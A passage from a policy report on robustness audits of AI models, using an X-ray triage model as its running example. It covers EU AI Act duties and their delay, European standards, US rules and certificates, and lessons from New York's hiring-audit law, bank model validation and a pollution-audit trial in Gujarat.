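| Medium | The X-ray model, with a radiologist reading every image | Full battery, internal auditor, shadow run | The developer's head of clinical safety |
| High | The same X-ray model, with nobody reading the images it does not flag | Full battery, outside auditor, shadow run at every hospital | The developer's head of clinical safety and the hospital's medical director |

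The X-ray model appears in two tiers, so the company should review its tier whenever a customer starts using the product differently. Someone outside the product team should confirm the tier, because the team saves time and money by choosing a lower one.

For medical products, labeling is likely to cost far more than computing. Suppose the test needs 200 true cases from each of three scanner types, and one X-ray in 20 shows the disease. Radiologists would have to read about 12,000 images, which would take 200 hours at one minute each. Confirming cases with CT scans would add to this. Renggli and colleagues assume that an engineer can label an example in two seconds, which may be reasonable for everyday photographs but not for X-rays.

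A small company can save the most work by narrowing its claim. If the claim covered one scanner type instead of three, the radiologists would read 4,000 images in about 67 hours. The company could also ask the hospital for images that its radiologists have already labelled, provided the auditor checks how they labelled them. If it releases rarely, it can run the tests by hand, but staged release is hard without suitable software. One Google team without such software said its only staged release was so painful that it would never do another.

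Some safeguards take little work, and even a company with two employees should keep them. It can write down the acceptance criterion before testing, save failed results and ask someone who didn't build the model to review the evidence. If neither employee is independent enough, the customer could provide a reviewer.

People still have to make the judgements on which the automatic tests depend. Software can calculate that a model missed 14 of 200 cases, but a radiologist has to judge how much harm those errors would do. Someone also has to decide whether it is reasonable to exclude children, whether the test images resemble those at the next hospital, and whether engineers have found the real cause of a failure. These judgements are easy to lose when staff leave. Several engineers told Shankar and colleagues that turnover made data checks hard to maintain, because new engineers struggled to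 interpret limits their former colleagues had set. The team should record the reason for each limit next to its value.

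## What laws and standards require

Hardly any law specifically requires a robustness audit. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring providers of high-risk systems to test for robustness and document the results. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, though, providers may assess the evidence themselves. US rules either apply to particular products or are voluntary, so a customer who wants an outside audit may have to ask for one in the contract.

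### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mainly binds providers. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Companies outside the EU are also bound if they sell a system in the EU or if people there use its output. The article numbers below follow the Act as amended in July 2026, using the text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

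The robustness duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists risky uses, such as scoring loan applicants, selecting job candidates and assessing whether a person entering the EU poses a health risk. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The X-ray triage model would probably count as a medical device under Annex I, while the visa-screening model would fall under Annex III.

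Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Under Article 15(4), providers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They may use backups or fail-safe plans, such as sending X-rays to radiologists in order of arrival when triage software fails. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

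Article 15(5) requires the provider to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks such as poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Neither paragraph specifies a test or a minimum score, and Article 15(2) only requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

Article 9, on risk management, is more specific about testing. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. These thresholds are close to the acceptance criterion in a robustness claim. But the provider chooses them, so the X-ray developer could set 0.80 instead of 0.90 and argue that this suits software that only reorders a queue.

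Article 13 requires providers to tell customers, in the instructions for use, the level of robustness for which they have tested the system and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If the developer knows that the X-ray model does worse on scanner C, the hospital should be able to read that in the instructions.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures. These must cover tests before, during and after development, how often the provider repeats them, how it manages changes to the AI system, and which managers and staff are responsible for what. These requirements, together with the technical documentation in Annex IV, overlap with much of the audit file described earlier.

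| Entry in the audit file | Closest duty in the Act |
|---|---|
| Claim and exclusions | Intended purpose, and circumstances that may affect robustness (Article 13) |
| Data provenance | Origin, selection and labelling of the training data; main characteristics of the test data (Annex IV) |
| Test plan | Metrics and thresholds defined before testing (Article 9) |
| Results | Test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed (Annex IV) |
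| Outside dependencies | Use of other companies' pre-trained systems and tools (Annex IV) |
| Residual risk | A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable (Article 9) |
| Expiry conditions | New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) |
| Decision-maker | Named signatory on the declaration of conformity (Annex V) |

A provider with a complete audit file would therefore have much of its legal paperwork ready, but a provider with the legal paperwork might not have a complete audit file. The Act has no rules on sample size or confidence intervals, so a provider could comply with Article 9 on paper with a test of 21 cases. The Act also doesn't require fresh data for testing a repaired model.

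### Who judges the evidence

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a product meets the law. Under Article 43, the provider does this alone for most uses in Annex III, through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

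Internal control under Annex VI could amount to a good internal audit, but the procedure doesn't require the people who check the evidence to be different from those who built the system. National authorities can demand the documentation for ten years after release, which gives a provider some reason to be careful. However, they may not look at it until something has gone wrong.

Other systems need an outside assessor called a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.

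| System | Group | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Loan-scoring model | Annex III | No |
| Visa-screening model | Annex III | No, unless it is also a medical device whose own law requires one |
| Software that identifies people in a crowd | Annex III, biometrics | Yes, unless the provider has fully applied official standards |
| X-ray triage model | Annex I, medical devices | Yes, normally as part of the medical device assessment |
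| Traffic-sign model that is a safety component of a car | Annex I, vehicles | Depends on vehicle law, because most of the Act does not apply directly |

A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, which are official European standards for complying with the Act, or substitute specifications from the Commission. If neither exists, a notified body must assess the system. The lack of standards therefore leads to more outside assessment of biometric systems, but it does not affect who assesses a loan-scoring model.

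Where relevant, a notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It also audits the quality management system periodically and can visit the premises where the provider develops the system. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed.

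This arrangement suits the X-ray claim, which depends on the training records. It works less well for claims about deliberate attacks, because testers need the weights to check them. A notified body could argue that tests without the weights prove too little, but it would have to do so for each system.

The main argument for self-assessment is that outside assessment of every recruitment tool and exam-marking system would need many qualified assessors, and EU countries have been slow to set up the bodies and authorities the Act already requires. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence about internal control will take time to collect because the duties have not yet begun.

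### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because standards and other guidance on how providers should comply were late, and because member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. The legislators concluded that keeping the old dates would have made compliance much more expensive. The law firm Cooley calls the missing standards the primary reason for the Annex III delay.

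*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that industry groups broadly welcomed the postponement. Two telecoms associations wanted the duties to start only a year after the standards were ready. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, objected to the delay, and non-governmental organisations questioned the need for it. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical. The estimate covers savings to businesses, not the harm that earlier testing would have prevented, so it doesn't show whether the delay is worthwhile overall.

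The Commission had proposed that the duties apply to Annex III systems six months, and to Annex I systems twelve months, after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available. The latest possible dates were December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. The final law makes these the fixed start dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties will now start even if the standards are late again.

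High-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date get further relief under Article 111(2), which exempts them until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold. If the developer sells version 2.4 of the X-ray model to one hospital in June 2028, it can keep selling that version to other hospitals after August without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although medical device law still applies. A system intended for public authorities, such as the visa model, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes it.

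This could discourage repairs, because version 2.4 may lose the exemption if the developer redesigns it to fix its weakness on scanner C. It is unclear whether retraining alone would count as a significant change in design. A hospital can reduce the problem by requiring in its contract that the developer fix known faults.

### The state of the European standards

The Act has no technical detail, so providers will look for it in harmonised standards. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard and sends it out for comment and a vote, a stage called the enquiry. After the standard is published, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

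Once a standard is cited, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the provider has met the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Following the standard remains voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must document its own solution.

In early October 2026, the four standards closest to a robustness audit were at very different stages.

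| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in June 2026; citation expected later in the year |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In preparation; draft listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026; no draft listed |

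EN 18286 was the first standard completed for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as translating legal requirements into processes that others can verify. The standard covers a provider's quality system. It can help the provider organise its tests and records, but a provider could follow it carefully and still choose the wrong test images.

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is closer to a technical audit. It supports Article 15(5), which covers attacks. Under the draft, the provider identifies the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities and threats, assesses the risks, and then chooses measures. The draft has separate clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria.

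The draft also lets a provider use another measure if a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible for a standard that covers every kind of AI, but someone competent has to judge the justification, and for the visa model that would normally be the provider itself.

Standards work on robustness to natural change is furthest behind. Robustness was originally part of a joint project with accuracy. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, still lists that project as "Accuracy and robustness". Since August, robustness has also had a separate project, "Part 5: Robustness", with its own DIN page under the same main title. The Commission's list of requested standards also treats accuracy and robustness as separate items. It is not clear how much of the robustness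 material will remain in the January draft of Part 2.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, if a standard's enquiry is positive, they will also skip the final vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. This saves time, but a serious gap reported during the enquiry might remain in the published standard.

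A separate robustness standard will almost certainly not be ready by the end of 2026. EN 18286 took about eight months from enquiry to approval, and CEN-CENELEC plans about the same time from enquiry to publication for prEN 18282. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to enter enquiry by about April 2027 to be published before the Annex III duties start that December. The Commission would then need to review it, and providers would need time to apply it. If the standard is not delivered on time, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity.

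A developer therefore has to plan its tests without waiting for the standard. It can write its own claim and acceptance criteria now and compare them later with whatever JTC 21 publishes.

### Whether general standards will be too vague

Most of these standards are horizontal, meaning that one document covers every kind of high-risk AI, so they can hardly be specific about the tests for any one kind. Tamponi and colleagues argue that such standards will leave providers with too much to interpret. They say the tests a system needs depend on its use, its data and its type of model. A tester might add blur or fog to images, for instance, but would use spelling mistakes and changed words for text. In a hospital, the relevant changes might be in the scanner model, the patient's size or the radiation dose.

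In its request, the Commission recognises that standards need to account for different sectors and uses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will be detailed enough to prevent the arbitrary choices mentioned earlier. If they are not, two companies could test similar products in very different ways and both claim to comply.

There is also a good case for general standards. The Act covers uses as different as exam marking and water supply, and many fields have no body ready to write their own robustness standard. A general standard gives them a common procedure and vocabulary, which would also help notified bodies that assess several types of product. A more detailed standard can do harm if the details are wrong. For example, a required sensitivity of 0.90 for all medical software would be too strict for some products and dangerously lax for others. Specific benchmarks also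 go out of date faster than a rule to fix the criterion before testing.

Tamponi and colleagues want both. Horizontal standards would set out shared principles and terms, alongside the field-specific lists of likely changes described earlier. Providers could also contribute to a public collection of benchmarks and methods, which would change faster than the standards. This seems the best way to divide the work. The general standard could require every provider to state the conditions it tested and justify those it left out, while a radiology standard could list scanner type among the conditions that every X-ray product must address.

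The Omnibus calls for standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and product laws such as the one on medical devices, but these are meant to build on the general standards cited in the Official Journal. The separate robustness standard has no draft yet, so a detailed one for medical imaging may not exist when the Annex I duties start in August 2028. In the meantime, professional bodies in radiology could publish a list of test conditions. The list would carry no legal presumption of conformity, but hospitals could use it when buying software.

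### Rules in the United States

In the US, manufacturers of medical software can handle frequent updates by asking the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks.

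Suppose the X-ray developer expects to add new scanner types. Its plan might require 200 confirmed cases from each new type, a lower confidence bound of at least 0.90 on sensitivity, and a limit on false alarms. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original product. The developer can then release a later version without another application only if the change falls within the plan and the version passes the plan's tests.

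These plans are optional, and no outside auditor has to check the results before each release. But they are valuable because the regulator sees the acceptance criteria before the developer knows whether a new version will meet them. The EU has a similar provision in Article 43(4), under which changes to a continuously learning system do not trigger a new assessment if the provider specified them in the original one.

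California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Such rules may help a hospital that has decided to pay for an audit choose a competent auditor, but they give a developer little reason to commission an audit if its customers aren't interested in one. Checks are mandatory mainly in particular fields, such as hiring software in New York City and models at banks.

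The most recent federal step is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "superintelligence" (the accord's term). The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

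Someone auditing a company's safety controls might confirm that the company has a procedure for testing new models, that staff followed it, and that the board committee received the results. A robustness auditor would check whether those tests were strong enough to support a claim about one version of one model. A company could pass the controls audit even if its procedure relies on weak attacks, like those many inventors of broken defences used. A model could also pass a robustness audit at a company with no procedures, if a skilled engineer tested it thoroughly before leaving.

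Audits of controls and audits of individual models are both worth having. Audits of controls make sense for a company that releases models every few weeks, because no outsider could examine each model in depth. But a hospital learns little from them about its own scanners.

### Certificates, customers and insurers

The same distinction applies to the best-known AI certificate, which is for ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, including risk assessment, internal audits and reviews by senior management. Any organisation can choose to adopt it and pay an independent body to certify compliance. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so it can't support the claim that an X-ray model keeps a sensitivity of 0.90 on a new scanner.

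An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for EN 18286. A company that already holds the certificate can probably reuse many of its procedures, but it will have to compare them with Article 17 of the Act.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a free, voluntary alternative, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, which is more realistic than the "any circumstances" of the ISO and IEC definition quoted earlier. It also recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors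 or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. A small company could follow that advice without paying for certification. But NIST does not certify anyone, so a buyer still needs to question a supplier's statement that it "follows the NIST framework".

Customers can ask for evidence about the model itself. A hospital that buys the X-ray software could require results for each scanner type it owns, an outside auditor's access to the training records, notice before every update, and the right to suspend payment if sensitivity falls below an agreed level. The AI Act does not prevent buyers from demanding more than the legal minimum. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but a purchasing group could ask for them on behalf of many hospitals.

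Insurers have a similar interest, since they may have to pay when a model fails. An insurer could make an audit a condition of cover, charge less for a system with good evidence, or exclude errors by the software. To set a fair price, it needs to know how often the model fails and how much each failure costs. The audit file, especially its results by subgroup and its estimate of residual risk, would be more useful for this than a management certificate, which supplies neither figure. The insurer should also check that the policy and the robustness claim have the same exclusions. Otherwise a hospital could believe that a new scanner is covered when neither document includes it.

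## What happened where audits were made compulsory

Few laws require robustness audits, so the closest evidence on the effects of making them compulsory comes from bias audits of hiring software in New York City, model validation in US banks, and pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each differs from a robustness audit, so its lessons apply only in part.

### Hiring software in New York City

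New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or decide whom to promote. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias by sex and race. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main result of a Local Law 144 audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio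 of 0.5 and comply.

A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students act as job seekers and search for audits and candidate notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, and an outsider cannot see how much weight either gives it. An employer for which no audit was found might also use no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have posted its audit somewhere hard to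 find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Employers have a motive to do this, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published low ratio could help somebody sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers held back bad results, but the figures are what one would expect if employers did.

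Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. It also rejects 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 are women, the tool advances only 45 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8 in this way.

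The required measure can also miss disparities in who gets selected. For tools that score candidates, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while hardly any women get an interview.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit firm Eticas, describe the required tests as a minimum and list unreliable data among the problems they met.

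Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

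This evidence is useful for deciding the scope, publication and enforcement of robustness audits. It is much less useful for judging whether compulsory tests would find technical faults, because Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to test a tool under changed conditions. Researchers can't even tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, since they see only the audits that employers choose to post.

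### Model validation in US banks

Banks use models to score borrowers, set prices and estimate losses. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on checking these models, and the work it describes is much closer to a robustness audit. Validators examine the reasoning behind a model and the data it uses, compare its predictions with what happened, and monitor it while it is in use. They can work for the bank, but generally should not have built the model or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes.

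Like other internal auditors, these validators have good access but limited independence. The developer of the X-ray model could copy the arrangement by having its validators report to the head of clinical safety instead of the head of sales, but the same company would still pay both the model's builders and its validators.

It is hard to say how well validation has worked. The guidance was in force for 15 years, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied heavily on it. That suggests large companies can keep up such reviews for years, but not that the reviews catch most faults. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that replaced the 2011 guidance that April, cites supervisory experience and industry feedback but gives no figures on faulty models.

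The new guidance is looser. It lets a bank fit its checks to its size and the risk of its models, and regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, says that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). Another, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), links the change to its efforts to reduce "unnecessary burden".

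Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* adds that the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It still covers other AI models, so it would apply to a model that scores loan applicants but not to a chatbot that advises them. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists independent challenge among the principles the new guidance emphasises. It is unclear whether banks will spend as much on independent challenge when regulators no longer criticise those that don't.

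### The pollution trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a randomized trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues conducted with the pollution regulator in Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollutants, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator.

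The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could ban those who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (around $480 at the time), while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

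The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random and changed the rules for them in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
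4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the factories still under the old rules, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. This let the researchers compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

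| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings that auditors reported just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and back-checks in the share of all readings within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reports continued, as auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

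Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the factories they had not chosen and that did not pay them. This means the new scheme did not get its result simply by attracting firms that were more honest.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction for water pollutants alone was 0.30 standard deviations. At factories whose wastewater received no further treatment, that is a reduction of about 60 milligrams per litre in one common measure of organic waste, or twice the legal limit. Air pollution hardly changed.

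The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.41, and a few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the estimated reduction. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

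Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to lose from accurate reports. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it had an effect, but everyone under the new rules received it at the same time. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings.

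The researchers tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per factory, but these figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and in a longer scheme the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. Participation also didn't increase. Around 30% of factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year, some because they claimed to be exempt, much as employers do in New York.

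The result on auditor payment should apply to AI better than the figures do. A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, just as a factory can. A second team can also repeat a robustness test, as it can a pollution reading. Repeating the test may be easier, because a frozen model version does not change between visits. But the Gujarat auditors had fixed methods and legal limits for each pollutant. Robustness auditors mostly have neither, so two honest teams could disagree about an X-ray model because they chose different images. A regulator would have to set the test procedure before it could use back-checks to judge auditors.

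Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. This probably applies to AI, since an auditor may spend weeks learning how a developer's data and software fit together.

### Why a complete checklist can give weak assurance

Suppose a law requires an annual robustness audit of the X-ray model. The auditor answers every item on the official form correctly, but the model still fails on scanner C.

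| Answer on the form | What the form doesn't record | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sensitivity measured: 0.93" | All the images came from scanners A and B | The regulator lists conditions that every audit must cover or justify leaving out | Indirect: gaps in the New York audits |
| "Pass mark met" | The developer chose the pass mark after seeing the result | The developer files the pass mark with an outside body before testing | Statistical reasoning; no trial of audits |
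| "Independent auditor appointed" | The developer turned down two stricter auditors | Random assignment, with payment from a central fund | Strong: the Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
| "Test report reviewed" | The auditor never ran the model | A second team repeats a random sample of tests | Fairly strong: back-checks were part of the Gujarat package |
| "Result sent to the regulator" | Nothing happens if the model fails | Penalties or a ban on use, which grow with the danger | Suggestive: the worst polluters cut emissions most |

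Narrow scope is the easiest of these faults to miss, because the audit may be accurate about everything it covers. The New York audits cover sex and race but not age or disability, so an applicant aged 60 learns nothing from them about age bias. The remedy, as suggested earlier for the European standards, is to make developers justify each condition they leave out.

A company can also choose among results after seeing them. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the most flattering figures. New York employers can simply leave a bad audit unpublished. To prevent both, the auditor could register the test plan in advance and send the final report straight to a public register. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository for audits, partly because they spent hundreds of hours searching for them.

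A register alone won't make reports truthful. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator, and under the old rules many of the readings were false. The scheme also had certification, limits on how long an audit firm could keep a client, and the threat of a ban. Policymakers often propose similar safeguards for AI auditors, and California's new rules include standards and a registry. These can keep out incompetent auditors, but the Gujarat results suggest they do little to stop a competent auditor from misreporting to keep a client.

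Checking documents has a similar weakness. The New York Comptroller's staff found far more potential problems than the city had, but they too were reviewing posted audits, not the tools themselves. For the X-ray model, a simple back-check could have a second team receive the same model file and a sealed set of images from the regulator, measure sensitivity on each scanner type, and compare its figures with the auditor's. If the auditor reported 0.93 on scanner C and the second team found 0.85 on a large enough sample, the regulator would have good reason to ask why the figures differed.

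A company that expects punishment for a bad audit result may avoid looking for one. In New York, the legal risk of publishing a low ratio was probably greater than the risk of publishing nothing. A regulator can reverse this incentive by punishing a missing or false audit more severely than an honestly reported failure, and by giving the developer time to fix the fault while the model is out of use.

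### The case for and against compulsion

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that companies left to themselves will test too little, or test mainly for show. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries that AI companies may run tests to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, wants companies to know that people who understand the technology will examine their systems and hold them accountable.

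There is also an economic argument for compulsory audits. A careful developer pays for tests that a careless competitor can skip, and a hospital may be unable to tell their products apart. Requiring every developer to pay for an audit removes the careful one's disadvantage. Patients bear much of the harm when a model fails, but they can't demand an audit themselves because they aren't party to the contract between developer and hospital.

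The most obvious objection to compulsory audits is their cost. A large company can absorb the 200 hours of labelling for the X-ray model more easily than a firm with two employees. The OCC expressed the same concern about banking when it referred to unnecessary burden. Supporters can point to the Gujarat scheme, which seemed to be worth its cost, but nobody has made a similar calculation for AI. Whether an AI audit is worth its cost will depend on how much harm the system can do.

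Critics also say the methods are not ready. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn in guidelines for policymakers that evaluating an AI model properly can require experts in fields such as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. If a law prescribes a method too early, companies may have to keep using a weak test after researchers have found a better one.

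This objection is stronger for claims about attacks than for claims about specific equipment. Auditors can already put a lower bound on an X-ray model's sensitivity on a named scanner, but usually not on its sensitivity under attack. A law could require such bounds for named equipment now and, for attacks, require only that developers report what they tried.

Few people have the skills for this work, so a sudden legal requirement could leave some companies with only poor auditors to hire. Wright and colleagues list the wait for an auditor as one possible reason why New York employers had posted nothing. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered for the new scheme than it could use, probably because it paid better, but those firms already existed, and AI auditors would first need training. A regulator could start by requiring audits of the most dangerous products and extend the requirement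 as more auditors become available.

The most serious objection is that a weak compulsory audit may be worse than none, because people trust it. When Local Law 144 took effect, news outlets reported that employers would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". The law required no such proof, and the audits could not have provided it. O'Shaughnessy adds that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to meet a legal requirement, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

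Bauer-Kahan says some evaluators worry about depending on the companies they assess and have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They want AI companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. As Jefferson Public Radio describes it, the letter is about how evaluators should work, and its signatories may disagree about whether the law should require audits.

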